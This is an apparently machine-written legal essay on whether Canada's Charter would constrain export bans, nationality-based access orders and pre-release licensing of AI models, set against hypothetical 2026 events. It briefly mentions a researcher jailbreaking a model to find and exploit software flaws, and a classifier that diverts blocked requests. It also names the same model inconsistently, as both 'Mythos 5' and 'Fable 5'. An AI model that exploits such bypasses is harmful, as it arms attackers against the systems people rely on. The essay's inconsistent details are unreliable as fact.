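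The leading case is *RWDSU v Dolphin Delivery* (1986). A union in a dispute with the courier Purolator planned to picket Dolphin Delivery, another courier that did business with Purolator. Dolphin obtained an injunction, and the union argued that the court order violated its freedom of expression. The Supreme Court held that the Charter does not apply to a lawsuit between private parties that rests only on the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. A court's order in such a lawsuit does not count as government action under the Charter.

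The Court added that judges should develop the common law consistently with Charter values. A user who sued Anthropic over a closed account could therefore mention freedom of expression, but would need a private legal claim, such as breach of contract. Legislation can also restrict private companies, as human rights codes do by prohibiting businesses from discriminating on certain grounds.

This leaves a great deal of power outside the Charter, because a few AI companies may have more control than any government department over which questions people can get answered. But if the Charter bound those companies, a judge might have to approve every developer's refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Developers also have their own freedom to decide what to publish. If private restrictions become a serious problem, a legislature can regulate them, and the Charter will apply to that legislation.

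Private bodies that carry out government programmes are an exception. *Eldridge v British Columbia* (1997) concerned deaf patients whose hospitals did not provide sign language interpreters. The hospitals were not part of the government, but they delivered publicly funded medical care on the province's behalf. The Supreme Court held that the Charter applied to that work and that the failure to provide interpreters violated the patients' equality rights.

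The exception is narrow. A company does not become subject to the Charter just because it receives public money, follows regulations or does something useful for the public. If a province bought chatbot subscriptions for its civil servants, the developer would be an ordinary supplier. If the province instead hired the developer to give medical advice to all residents as part of public health care, the Charter would probably apply to that service, but it would not apply to the rest of the developer's business.

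In the first days after Mythos 5's release, Anthropic decided which organisations could use the model. From 26 June, the US government required a licence for any organisation not on Lutnick's list. If a Canadian minister had written such a list, an organisation left off it could have argued that the minister had limited its Charter rights, but it could not have made that argument about Anthropic's earlier choices.

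After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the US government on expanding access to Mythos 5. If a developer made a similar arrangement with the Canadian government, a Canadian hospital denied access would have to find out who had made that decision before it could know whether the Charter applied.

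## The same export order if Canada had made it

Current Canadian export law would give Ottawa only part of the power it would need to copy the June order. The law controls goods and technology that leave the country, and very little of it concerns the nationality of people inside Canada.

### What Canada's export law covers

Canada's *Export and Import Permits Act* (1985) lets the federal cabinet put goods and technology on an Export Control List for several purposes. These include keeping things of a "strategic nature or value" away from places where their use might harm Canada's security, and carrying out an arrangement with other governments. Exporting a listed item generally requires a permit from the Minister of Foreign Affairs, and exporting without a required permit is an offence.

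Much of the list comes from lists that Canada negotiates with other countries in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on weapons and on civilian items with military uses. These groups decide by consensus, which can be slow, so Canada has started adding its own controls, mostly under item 5506. In the Government of Canada's *Export Control List* (1989), that item covers quantum computers, some equipment for making advanced chips, and related software. The 2025 additions do not target algorithms, models or data, according to *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls*, a bulletin from the law firm Lavery.

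In April 2026 the government proposed adding advanced chips, and computers containing them, to item 5506. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026) sets the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 6,000. This score is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number being multiplied. A chip that does 375 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers just reaches the threshold, because 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000.

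The proposal has no entry for AI models. Four months later, Cassels' *Export Controls on Software, Transfers in the Cloud, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the amendments as proposed and noted that Canada "has yet to directly target specific AI models or systems".

A few existing entries might cover a model in unusual circumstances. The foreign ministry's *Export and brokering controls handbook* (Global Affairs Canada, 2019) describes a catch-all that requires a permit for any item likely to end up in a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. This could stop a developer from sending a model's weights to a foreign weapons laboratory, but it does not cover cyberattacks. Another entry covers American goods and technology of every kind, which might matter if a Canadian company had built its model on American open weights. The list also includes certain intrusion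 software, but the international text behind that entry concerns software specially designed for the purpose, so a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws probably does not qualify.

It is also doubtful that an ordinary subscriber abroad receives an export. Global Affairs Canada's November 2025 guidance on cloud storage, *Notice to exporters no 1159*, says controlled technology has been transferred if there is a "reasonable possibility" that someone outside Canada could examine it. The possibility must be more than remote, but it need not be probable. Someone in Paris who types questions into a model hosted in Toronto cannot examine its weights. An answer containing controlled technical information could be a transfer, as Lavery warns developers. But cabinet could not turn every use of a model into an export just by listing the model, because the Act itself defines a transfer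 as disposing of technology or disclosing its content.

Cabinet would also have to follow a slower procedure than Lutnick did. Global Affairs Canada's *Amendment to A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2026) explains that Canada must amend the regulation to adopt a control on its own. The April proposal allowed 30 days for comments and would take effect 30 days after final publication. Cabinet could probably move faster in a crisis, but a minister could not add a model to the list by writing to its developer.

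### Foreigners living in Canada

The biggest gap concerns people inside the country. The Act defines a transfer as going "from a place in Canada to a place outside Canada", so showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Montreal is not a transfer and needs no permit. Under the cloud guidance, a Canadian citizen who opens controlled files in Paris does need one. In Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs*, two lawyers call the American focus on national origin "diametrically opposed" to the Canadian approach. They add that Quebec's human rights charter prohibits discrimination based on national origin, so a Quebec company can find it hard to satisfy both the charter and an American business partner.

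Canada's nearest counterpart to the American deemed export rule is the Controlled Goods Program under the Defence Production Act. The program restricts who may examine, possess or transfer certain goods, mainly military ones, within Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Exemptions from registration in the Controlled Goods Program*, temporary workers, foreign students and visitors generally need a certificate before they can handle these goods. The program treats permanent residents who ordinarily live in Canada like citizens.

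To get a certificate for a temporary worker, an employer submits the worker's passport, work permit and criminal record certificates from the countries where they have recently lived. Officials then assess the security risk, which can take up to 30 business days. A foreigner who passes can do the work. Lutnick's order included no such assessment of individual users.

The program does not cover general-purpose chatbots, so an order against foreigners in Canada would need new legislation. If a minister tried to make one under the current export statute, a court could quash it for lack of authority. The government could not justify the order under section 1 either, because it would not be prescribed by law under the rule from *Little Sisters*.

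### A hypothetical Canadian order

Suppose Parliament passes a statute that lets cabinet restrict access to AI models for national security reasons, and does not use the notwithstanding clause. A researcher then finds a way around the safeguards on a Canadian developer's best model, and gets it to find software flaws and write code that exploits them. Cabinet responds with a regulation, with no end date, that forbids the developer to let any foreign national use the model, in Canada or abroad. The developer has never checked its customers' nationality, so it switches the model off for everyone that evening.

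"Foreign national" here means, as in Canadian immigration law, a person who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Lutnick's letter made much the same distinction.

A regulation is easier to analyse than a letter because the Oakes test applies to it directly, as it did to Alberta's photo rule. If the statute instead let a minister send an order to one company, a court would probably review the order under *Doré* and defer more to the government, but the same evidence and alternatives would matter.

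### Who could challenge it

The developer has the simplest claim under section 2(b). If the model's answers are expression, the regulation restricts that expression by barring the developer from answering certain people. Foreign nationals living in Canada could also sue, because section 2(b) protects "everyone". Customers abroad probably could not, but the developer could raise the loss of those customers in its own claim.

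Citizens and permanent residents lost the model too, although the regulation left them free to use it. The government would say that the developer cut them off, and could note that Clearview's similar argument about technical difficulty failed. The citizens would answer that the shutdown was predictable, since Anthropic had done the same in June 2026. In *Canada v Bedford* (2013), a challenge to prostitution laws, the Supreme Court held that a law can be responsible for a harm under section 7 without being its only or main cause. A judge could apply the same reasoning to expression.

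That answer is strongest in the first weeks. If the developer still had not built a way to check customers' status after a year, the shutdown would look more like a business decision. Citizens could still object to having to show identity papers to ask a chatbot a question.

### The equality claim

Foreign nationals have a further argument under section 15 of the Charter, which guarantees every individual equality without discrimination. The section lists grounds such as race, sex and national or ethnic origin. Courts can add similar grounds, and citizenship was the first they added.

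They did so in *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British citizen and permanent resident of Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except Canadian citizenship. The Supreme Court held that the requirement discriminated against him, partly because non-citizens cannot vote and lawmakers can easily overlook their interests. A majority also found the discrimination unjustified. The province had argued that citizenship showed familiarity with Canadian institutions and commitment to the country, but many non-citizens have both, and plenty of citizens lack them.

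*Andrews* helps a foreign student who has lost access to a model, but her position is not quite the same, because Andrews was a permanent resident and the hypothetical regulation does not restrict permanent residents. The government would argue that the regulation distinguishes people by immigration status, which the Federal Court of Appeal declined to accept as a protected ground in *Toussaint v Canada* (2011). The student could reply that the regulation excludes no citizens, and that a rule can discriminate against a group without burdening every member of it. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in a 1989 human rights case, holding that discrimination against pregnant women is sex discrimination even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

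She would also have to show that the regulation reinforces or worsens a disadvantage. Losing one chatbot may seem minor next to exclusion from a profession, but it is more serious if her classmates or co-workers can use the model and she can't, or if an employer stops hiring foreigners because they can't use the company's main tool. The regulation also treats foreigners as a security risk based on their citizenship alone.

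The total shutdown complicates her claim because, for the moment, everyone has lost the model. But the regulation still treats her differently from citizens. If the developer restored service to citizens, she would remain cut off, and a court need not wait for that to happen to examine the rule.

Even if she proves discrimination, the government can try to justify it. In *Lavoie v Canada* (2002), most of the judges thought a preference for citizens in federal civil service hiring infringed section 15, but the Court upheld the preference. A court could give a security rationale more weight than the aim in *Lavoie*, which was largely to encourage people to become citizens. But the civil service preference did not stop non-citizens from applying.

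### Stating the objective

The government would probably describe its objective broadly, as protecting national security from the misuse of AI. A court would accept that this is pressing and substantial. But citizens can misuse the model too. If the government is worried about anyone who might attack a hospital's computers, it would struggle to explain why a criminal with a Canadian passport may keep using the model.

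The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced a similar problem in the 2004 Belmarsh case. Parliament had allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. The power did not cover British suspects, who posed the same kind of threat. The judges held that it was disproportionate and discriminatory. A challenger in Canada would cite the ruling, although it does not bind Canadian courts and imprisonment is far worse than losing access to an AI model.

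The government could avoid that problem with a narrower objective, such as stopping foreign military and intelligence services from using the model to find and exploit software flaws. Leaving out citizens would then be a less obvious gap, though a foreign service can recruit them. But hardly any of the foreigners covered by the regulation work for such a service. It also restricts people and companies unrelated to the objective, such as a Brazilian nurse in Winnipeg or a Belgian software company.

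Ottawa might have a third objective, keeping its allies' trust. In the April chip proposal, officials said that weak Canadian controls could lead other governments to stop exporting sensitive technology to Canada. If Washington threatened to cut off Canadian access to American models unless Ottawa restricted a Canadian one, avoiding that loss would be a serious objective regardless of how dangerous the Canadian model was. But it would have to be cabinet's real reason at the time it acted, and the government would need to prove the threat. A court would also ask whether the allies had demanded a ban on all foreigners or would have accepted a milder restriction.

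### Whether a few months' delay is worth anything

On rational connection, the challenger would mainly argue that an adversary can get similar help elsewhere. A foreign service could run an open-weight model without opening an account with anyone. If that model could already find and exploit the same flaws, the regulation would keep very little from the service. If open-weight models were a few months behind, the regulation would only delay the service.

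Anthropic found that less capable models could spot the same flaws as Fable 5, which supports the challenger's argument. Riehl also quotes the company as saying that the bypass exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". If the bypass on the Canadian model were similar, a foreign service would lose little by switching to another model.

But the government could reasonably reply that a delay can prevent harm even if everyone knows it will end. If defenders get a capability six months before attackers do, they can use it to find flaws in their own software, write fixes and persuade people to install them. Attackers will then find fewer flaws still open when they get the same capability.

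The strength of this reply depends partly on how far the Canadian model is ahead of the models anyone can download. A lead of a few weeks would give defenders little time to repair anything, but half a year would give them a good deal. Average scores on general tests are only a rough guide to any single skill, so the government would do better to compare the Canadian model with the downloadable ones on the specific attacks it fears.

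The other is who gets to use the model during the delay. In the hypothetical, the developer has switched it off for everyone, including the people who protect Canadian hospitals and power companies. Those defenders and foreign attackers would both have to use something else. An order intended to give defenders a head start should at least ensure that they keep access to the model.

Even so, the regulation would probably pass this undemanding step, because keeping one strong model from some hostile users for a few months may further the government's aim. The weak points would matter much more in the next two steps.

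### Narrower measures

At minimal impairment, the government would have to explain why the order covered every foreigner. A challenger could start with the government's own export practice. When it proposed the chip controls, it wrote that "no other options were considered". That mattered little for a regulation expected to produce at most 22 extra permit applications a year, from companies that mostly do not make the products. If the government wrote the same about a regulation that cut millions of people off from a source of information, challengers could cite the statement as evidence that it had not looked for a less restrictive measure.

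Cabinet could have limited the ban to listed countries or users. Canada already requires a permit for every export to certain listed countries (only North Korea in 2019), and its sanctions laws name particular people and organisations. Many of its strategic controls, including the proposed chip controls, exempt exports to the United States. It would be hard to explain banning Americans from a Canadian chatbot while letting Canadian companies ship them advanced chips without a permit.

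Without some check on identity, neither the narrow ban nor the broad one will stop a competent intelligence service. The government would argue that a Russian officer can evade the narrow ban by pretending to be Portuguese, but he can also evade the broad one by pretending to be Canadian.

Verified identity is therefore the more important alternative. The developer could ask customers for official documents and compare them with sanctions lists, or the government could assess foreigners one by one, as the Controlled Goods Program does. That program suits an aerospace company with a few hundred foreign engineers, but a 30-day assessment would not work for everyone who wants to use a model for ordinary tasks such as homework. The developer could limit the checks to customers who want the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. This would leave most people unaffected, provided the developer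 can separate those functions from the rest.

Identity checks also deter expression. People ask chatbots about illness, sexuality, debt and politics, and some will stop asking if they have to show a passport. A court should not assume that checking everyone is a milder measure than banning some people. It is clearly milder for a foreign national in Canada, but it may be worse than the regulation as written for a citizen who values anonymity.

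A version with stronger safeguards would avoid much of this difficulty. Riehl reports that since Anthropic added its new classifier, Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets some kind of answer. Users of every nationality keep the service and lose only Fable 5's answers to dangerous requests and to some harmless ones that resemble them. But the classifier targets one technique, and a foreign intelligence service, with time and skilled staff, may find another. If the government's aim is to stop professionals, it could fairly argue that a filter that stops amateurs would not achieve that aim "in a real and substantial manner."

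That reply depends on whether the government tested the safeguards. If it banned the model before trying to break the improved version, it would be guessing about the alternative that best protects users.

Cabinet could also have set a short time limit. A ban that expired after 30 days unless cabinet published reasons for renewing it would give officials time to test the model and the developer time to repair it. The limit would reduce what people covered by the ban lost, though it would not make the ban any fairer to them. It also fits the government's own argument about delay, because if the ban's purpose is to stay ahead of the open-weight models, it no longer serves that purpose once they catch up.

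### Whether the American reversal proves the point

The Commerce Department lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them. A challenger would cite this as proof that a narrower measure works, since the US government accepted a better classifier and promises of cooperation instead of a ban.

The proof is not that strong. Anthropic trained the classifier after the order, so it was not available as an alternative on 12 June. The order may also have persuaded the company to act so quickly. Security experts and customers were pressing the government to back down, and it could have withdrawn the order for political reasons without concluding that the models were safe. If the original order was a mistake, its withdrawal shows only that the US government corrected it.

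The episode would be much stronger evidence against a later Canadian order. A cabinet that acted after June 2026 would know that a developer might shut down its whole service, that a partial exemption for named organisations was possible, and that a developer had built a new safeguard within about two weeks. It could not call these points hindsight, as the federal government does in the convoy case. It would need to show that it had considered asking for the safeguard first, or had at least ordered a short suspension while the developer built one.

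### Ottawa's order against TikTok

Canada's order against TikTok was narrower. On 6 November 2024, cabinet ordered the company to close its Canadian business, citing national security. It used the Investment Canada Act, which allows the government to review foreign investments. The South China Morning Post reports that the government did not block the app or stop people from posting on it. TikTok says it has more than 14 million monthly users in Canada.

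This difference matters for section 2(b). The order directly affected the company's offices and staff, and affected users only indirectly, if at all. A government worried about a developer could likewise restrict its investments, contracts or data centres without deciding who may use the model.

The narrower measure may also have been weak. If officials feared that a foreign state could collect Canadians' data or influence what they watched, closing an office in Toronto would do little to prevent either while the app still worked. It could also leave the government with fewer people in Canada to question. The government would use this against the challenger, because an alternative must still serve the government's aim.

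No court decided whether the order was lawful. TikTok challenged it, and in January 2026 a Federal Court judge set it aside without giving reasons. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, pointed out that the government had itself asked for this, although early reports treated it as a defeat for the government. The two sides had settled, and the matter went back to Industry Minister Mélanie Joly for another review.

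On 9 March 2026, Joly let the company stay in return for legally binding undertakings, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026). In 16 months, the government had gone from closing the business to regulating it by agreement. By contrast, it ordered Hikvision Canada in June 2025 to cease all operations in the country, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions*.

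A challenger could fairly cite the TikTok case to show that undertakings are a real option, since Ottawa has accepted them from a company it once considered too risky to keep. An AI developer could promise to report attempted misuse, block particular accounts and let officials test new safeguards. But the case does not prove that such promises would contain a dangerous model, because TikTok's undertakings dealt with different risks and it is too early to know how well they work.

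### The final balancing and each side's best case

If the regulation survived minimal impairment, a court would weigh its actual benefits against its harms. The regulation would delay some hostile users, but not those who used false papers or another model. In exchange, the developer would lose customers, foreigners would be treated as suspects, and people in Canada would lose access to the model. The developer may also lose its foreign engineers' help in repairing the safeguards.

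The regulation's benefit is greatest at the start, when no downloadable model can do the same thing, and shrinks as others catch up. Its harm grows as people abandon projects, companies move their work elsewhere and foreign employees leave. A regulation that a court might uphold in its first month could therefore be indefensible in its eighth, which is a strong reason to object to one with no end date.

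The government would have its best case with a different order from the one in the hypothetical. It would have evidence that a foreign service was already using the model through accounts held by people living in Canada. Officials would have tested the model and found that it could do something no downloadable model could. They would have asked the developer for identity checks or a better filter, and learned that neither could be ready for weeks. Cabinet would then have ordered a 30-day suspension, with exemptions for hospitals and other defenders. On those facts, a court might well defer to the government, even though some innocent foreigners would lose access to the model for a month.

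The order as written would most likely fail at minimal impairment. The challenger could accept that the danger was real and that some restriction was justified. She would argue that cabinet used nationality instead of finding out who was dangerous, even though it already assesses foreigners individually when they work on military equipment. She would add that cabinet made no exception for allies or residents, did not wait to test a repaired model, and set no date for reviewing the order. The government would have to justify each of these choices convincingly, and a general appeal to national security would not be enough.

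## Government review and licensing of models before release

The June order took away two models that Anthropic had already released. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered officials to design a process for reviewing models before release, a process his administration calls voluntary. If Canadian officials copied this process informally and a court found that they had pressured developers, the government could not justify the resulting limit under section 1. It would have a much better chance of justifying a limit set by a statute with published criteria.

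### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to use it early. Those 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

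Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took longer than 30 days.

The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. Two White House offices asked the company to offer the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

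About 20 companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But Quartz (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but objected to making the process a "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

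Officials finished the framework at the start of August and chose not to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. A month later, Axios quoted a source who said the government in effect expected companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

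The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), these include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies identifying which partners were cleared to use a model before release. The group had also asked what legal authority the framework rested on, and the government pointed to a draft executive order, which it also withheld.

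### Whether the American system is voluntary

The administration denies that it licenses models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve private companies' releases. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the voluntary design as a possible weakness because a major developer could decline to take part.

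The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system but says the steps together amount to one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

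The critics have the better argument about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening, and could hardly treat a request from the same administration as optional. The messages clearing particular partners also look more like permission than advice. It is harder to judge how the framework has worked since August, because the public does not know what happens to a developer that declines.

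Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. An informal request lets officials avoid that problem, unless a court finds that the request was really an order.

### Informal requests from Canadian officials

Suppose a Canadian minister phones a Toronto developer and asks it to hold back a new model for 30 days, then offer it first to companies on a government list. The developer agrees, although no statute gives the minister this power and nobody outside the department has seen the criteria.

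The Charter binds the minister, but a user who challenges the delay must show that the minister caused it, not that the company simply chose it. Canadian courts have considered a similar question mainly in criminal cases. In *R v Broyles* (1991), police arranged for a murder suspect's friend to visit him in jail and get him talking. The Supreme Court asked whether the conversation would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. In the case of GPT-5.6, a challenger could easily show that the launch would have been different without the government's involvement, because Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request.

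The government would prefer to rely on *R v Buhay* (2003), in which security guards at a Winnipeg bus depot smelled marijuana and searched a locker on their own initiative. The Court held that the guards were not acting for the state, and that general police encouragement to help detect crime does not usually make a private person a state agent. A minister's speech urging developers to be careful would be similar general encouragement, but a request about one model, with a list of approved customers, is closer to *Broyles*.

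Causation should not be enough by itself, because a minister may simply persuade a developer that its model is dangerous. In *R v Big M Drug Mart* (1985), a religious freedom case, Canada's Supreme Court defined coercion broadly to include indirect ways of limiting people's choices. The US Supreme Court dealt with the problem more directly in *NRA v Vullo* (2024), where a gun rights group accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. The court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone else's speech. Relevant facts include the official's power over the company and whether the official's words would reasonably sound like a threat.

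A Canadian court could sensibly make the same distinction. Officials who discover a serious flaw should be able to warn a developer within hours, and treating every warning as a limit on expression might discourage them. But the minister may also control the developer's government contracts or be able to order a national security review of its investors. A request becomes coercive if the developer has reason to fear such consequences for refusing.

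If a challenger proved coercion and a limit on expression, the government would lose before the court reached the four steps of the Oakes test. The limit would not be prescribed by law, because the minister had neither statutory authority nor a published rule.

If a statute let the minister delay a model's release, the statute would supply the legal basis, so unpublished criteria would not defeat the restriction in the same way. A court would probably treat the criteria as internal guidance and review each decision under *Doré*. Secrecy would still make a decision harder to defend, because the minister would have to explain how it took freedom of expression into account.

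The bigger obstacle may be getting the case to court. A developer that needs the minister's goodwill has little reason to sue, and its users may never learn about the phone call. In *Murthy v Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that US officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts. They lost because they could not adequately connect that pressure to the restrictions they complained of. Canadian rules on who may sue are more generous, but a Canadian user would have similar trouble proving the connection. Even a successful user might get only a declaration, since a ruling against the minister would not oblige a private developer to release its model.

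### Little Sisters and the customs officers

Canadian customs officers have long decided whether people may receive certain books. Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium, which opened in Vancouver in 1983, imported gay and lesbian literature from the United States. Officers often seized its books, including works that were not erotic, according to Quimbee's *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada (Minister of Justice)*. The store fought the customs law for ten years. Lexpert reports that the store called the scheme an unacceptable prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone can publish or sell the material. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints, but Canadian courts assess them under section 1 like other limits.

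In 2000, Justice Ian Binnie, writing for six of the Supreme Court's nine judges, upheld the power to stop obscene books at the border, since Parliament could also make it a crime to sell them inside Canada. Parliament could leave the first decision to a customs officer because the importer could eventually appeal to a court. If the officer did not classify a book within 30 days, the importer's own classification stood.

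The statute made importers prove that their books were not obscene, a reverse onus like the one in *Oakes*. The Court held that the government could not apply that rule to obscenity, so officials had to prove that a book was obscene.

The scheme worked badly in practice. Officers had little training and too little time to read what they were judging. They singled out Little Sisters, while a mainstream Vancouver bookseller received some of the same titles without trouble. Their manual treated depictions of anal sex as obscene well after the government's lawyers had advised otherwise. The Court declared that customs officials had violated the store's freedom of expression and equality rights. The statute did not authorise this treatment, so the government could not justify it under section 1.

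Binnie blamed the officials and upheld most of the statute, reasoning that Parliament was entitled to assume they would apply it constitutionally. Justice Frank Iacobucci and two other judges thought that a scheme that produced so many mistakes for so long was itself defective. They would have struck down the border ban on obscene material to make Parliament write better safeguards.

Later events support Iacobucci's worry. The majority did not order specific reforms, partly because the government said it had already improved the system. Customs officers then stopped four more books. The store sued again and asked for public money to fund the case. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada refused, with Binnie and Justice Morris Fish dissenting, so the store gave up the lawsuit. Binnie thought the case could have shown whether customs had kept its promises.

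A government defending AI licensing would cite *Little Sisters* because the Court allowed officials to examine expression before the public received it, but a challenger would cite it to show that a right of appeal may be of little use to a small business that must appeal repeatedly.

### How a model differs from a book

Unlike customs officers, who judged books by their content, a licensing agency would mainly judge a model by what it can do, such as breaking into a protected network. Different examiners can repeat a test of that ability and compare results, whereas two officers can easily disagree about whether a novel is obscene. An agency that tested only such abilities could also argue more easily that its purpose was not to control content.

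Other differences help the challenger. Selling obscene books was already a crime in Canada, so the border rule kept out material that nobody could lawfully sell there. A frontier model is not illegal in itself, and most of what it produces is harmless. Refusing a model also blocks every answer it would have given, whereas a shop that is refused one book can still sell all its others.

Unlike a book, an AI model can change after an official approves it. The developer can update it, connect it to new tools or change its filters, so the tests that supported its licence may soon provide little information about the product people use. The government might then want to review every update, which would make the restriction much heavier. A more moderate statute would require another review only when a change substantially increased a dangerous capability or weakened a safeguard.

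### A licensing statute and the four steps

Suppose Parliament requires a developer to submit a model to an agency before offering it in Canada, but only if the model has dangerous capabilities listed in a published regulation, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The agency has 30 days to test the model and can extend the review once, by another 30 days, if it gives written reasons. If it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The agency can refuse approval only if the model gives attackers substantial new help that the model's safeguards do not block. It must give written reasons for a refusal, and the developer can appeal to a court, where the agency must prove its case.

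The statute would probably limit freedom of expression under section 2(b) because nobody in Canada could use the model during the review. But the limit would be prescribed by law. The agency could keep its test questions secret, as examiners do, as long as it published the skills it tested and the score that would trigger a review.

Preventing serious attacks on computer systems is plainly a pressing and substantial objective. Review seems rationally connected to that objective, because testers may find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in time for the developer to fix it. They will miss some problems, as US officials reportedly did with Fable 5, but a court would not demand perfect testing at this step.

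Foreign models pose a more serious difficulty. If Canada delayed an American model for 30 days, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Halifax, but the hospital's security staff could not use it to find flaws first. The delay would protect the hospital only from attackers who depended on access in Canada. The benefit is clearer for a model built in Canada if the statute also lets the agency delay its release abroad.

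The government could reply that if Canadian testers found a problem, the foreign developer might fix it for everyone. That is a good reason for Canada to test foreign models, but a weaker reason to keep Canadians from using them during the tests. At the minimal impairment stage, a challenger could propose that Canada accept a trusted ally's test results and run its own tests only to fill gaps. The ally would have to share its results, and the unpublished American framework gives little reason for confidence that the United States would.

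Parliament could also require notice instead of approval. The developer would notify the agency 30 days before releasing a model and could go ahead unless the agency objected. The wait might be just as long, but a busy or timid agency could not block a release by doing nothing. The hypothetical statute provides part of this benefit by letting the developer proceed when the agency misses its deadline.

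In the final balancing, a court would compare the harm the reviews prevented with what users lost. A month's delay might well be justified for a Canadian model that is unusually good at attacking computers. Delaying all foreign models for a month would be much harder to defend, because people elsewhere would already be using them.

### Threshold, delay and exemptions

The threshold for review matters most because it determines how much expression the statute restricts. A rule for every "state-of-the-art" model would cover the year's best model even if it were harmless, and might exclude a dangerous model once a newer one surpassed it. A threshold based on specific abilities fits the objective better, but it would need regular updates because an ability that is alarming today may be common next year.

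Some governments have set regulatory thresholds based on the amount of computation needed to train a model. This amount is easy to calculate before any testing, but it measures the size of the training effort and doesn't establish how dangerous the model is. A sensible statute could use computation to decide which models receive a quick initial test, and reserve the full review for models that show dangerous capabilities in that test.

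The government should also be able to explain the length of the delay. The Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after the limited preview began, although officials had seen the model before then. A challenger could ask why a Canadian agency needed 30 days or more. The agency might reasonably answer that some dangerous abilities take weeks to test, but it would need evidence about its own tests. It should not take the 30-day figure from an American order that doesn't explain why Washington chose it or what testers can do in that time.

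The agency could let hospitals, banks and software maintainers use a model during the review to repair their systems, while the public waited. This would preserve some of the benefit that a total delay would lose. But the agency would need to publish criteria for choosing the early users, and small organisations would need a realistic way to apply. Otherwise early access would go to companies that already know the right officials. Reserving only the strongest cyber functions for verified specialists would be less restrictive than making the public wait for the whole model.

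Researchers need an exemption, since outside experts often find problems that the developer missed. The statute could let them test an unapproved model on secure computers and publish their findings, provided they leave out the details of any working attack. A safety rule that prevented independent testing would be difficult to justify as a minimal impairment.

An exemption for small developers is less straightforward. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing staff, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished American rules favour them. But a model that can shut down a power plant is equally dangerous regardless of its developer's size. If Parliament exempted every small company, a challenger could argue that the government did not believe the capability was as dangerous as it claimed. Free testing and help with the paperwork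 would reduce the burden on small developers without exempting dangerous models. Most small developers would not need an exemption if the threshold covered only the most dangerous capabilities.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this kind of design. The American framework leaves them out, which protects open publication. But nobody can withdraw these models after release, so the safety argument for reviewing them first is stronger than for a model on a company's servers. Refusing to approve one would also do more harm, because it would stop other people from studying, changing and running the model themselves. A court would probably want particularly strong evidence that the model was dangerous and that delaying its release would make a difference.

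### The safety case and the power to refuse

A developer has a financial reason to release its model early and may persuade itself that its safeguards are good enough. Review before release gives someone without that incentive a chance to check. The Congressional Research Service notes that it may also give agencies earlier warning of vulnerabilities and ways of abusing a model. Review before release can also be less disruptive than a sudden shutdown, because customers have not yet built their work around the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* harshly criticises the order against Anthropic but notes that the company itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

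Pre-release review comes too late to prevent accidents during a developer's own testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It may also give the public false confidence in an approved model that later proves dangerous. These limits are reasons to add other safeguards, but they do not show that review is useless.

The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue by refusing a license can use that power to extract concessions, including control over what models say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. If the list of approved users were secret, the Democrats might not find out until after the vote.

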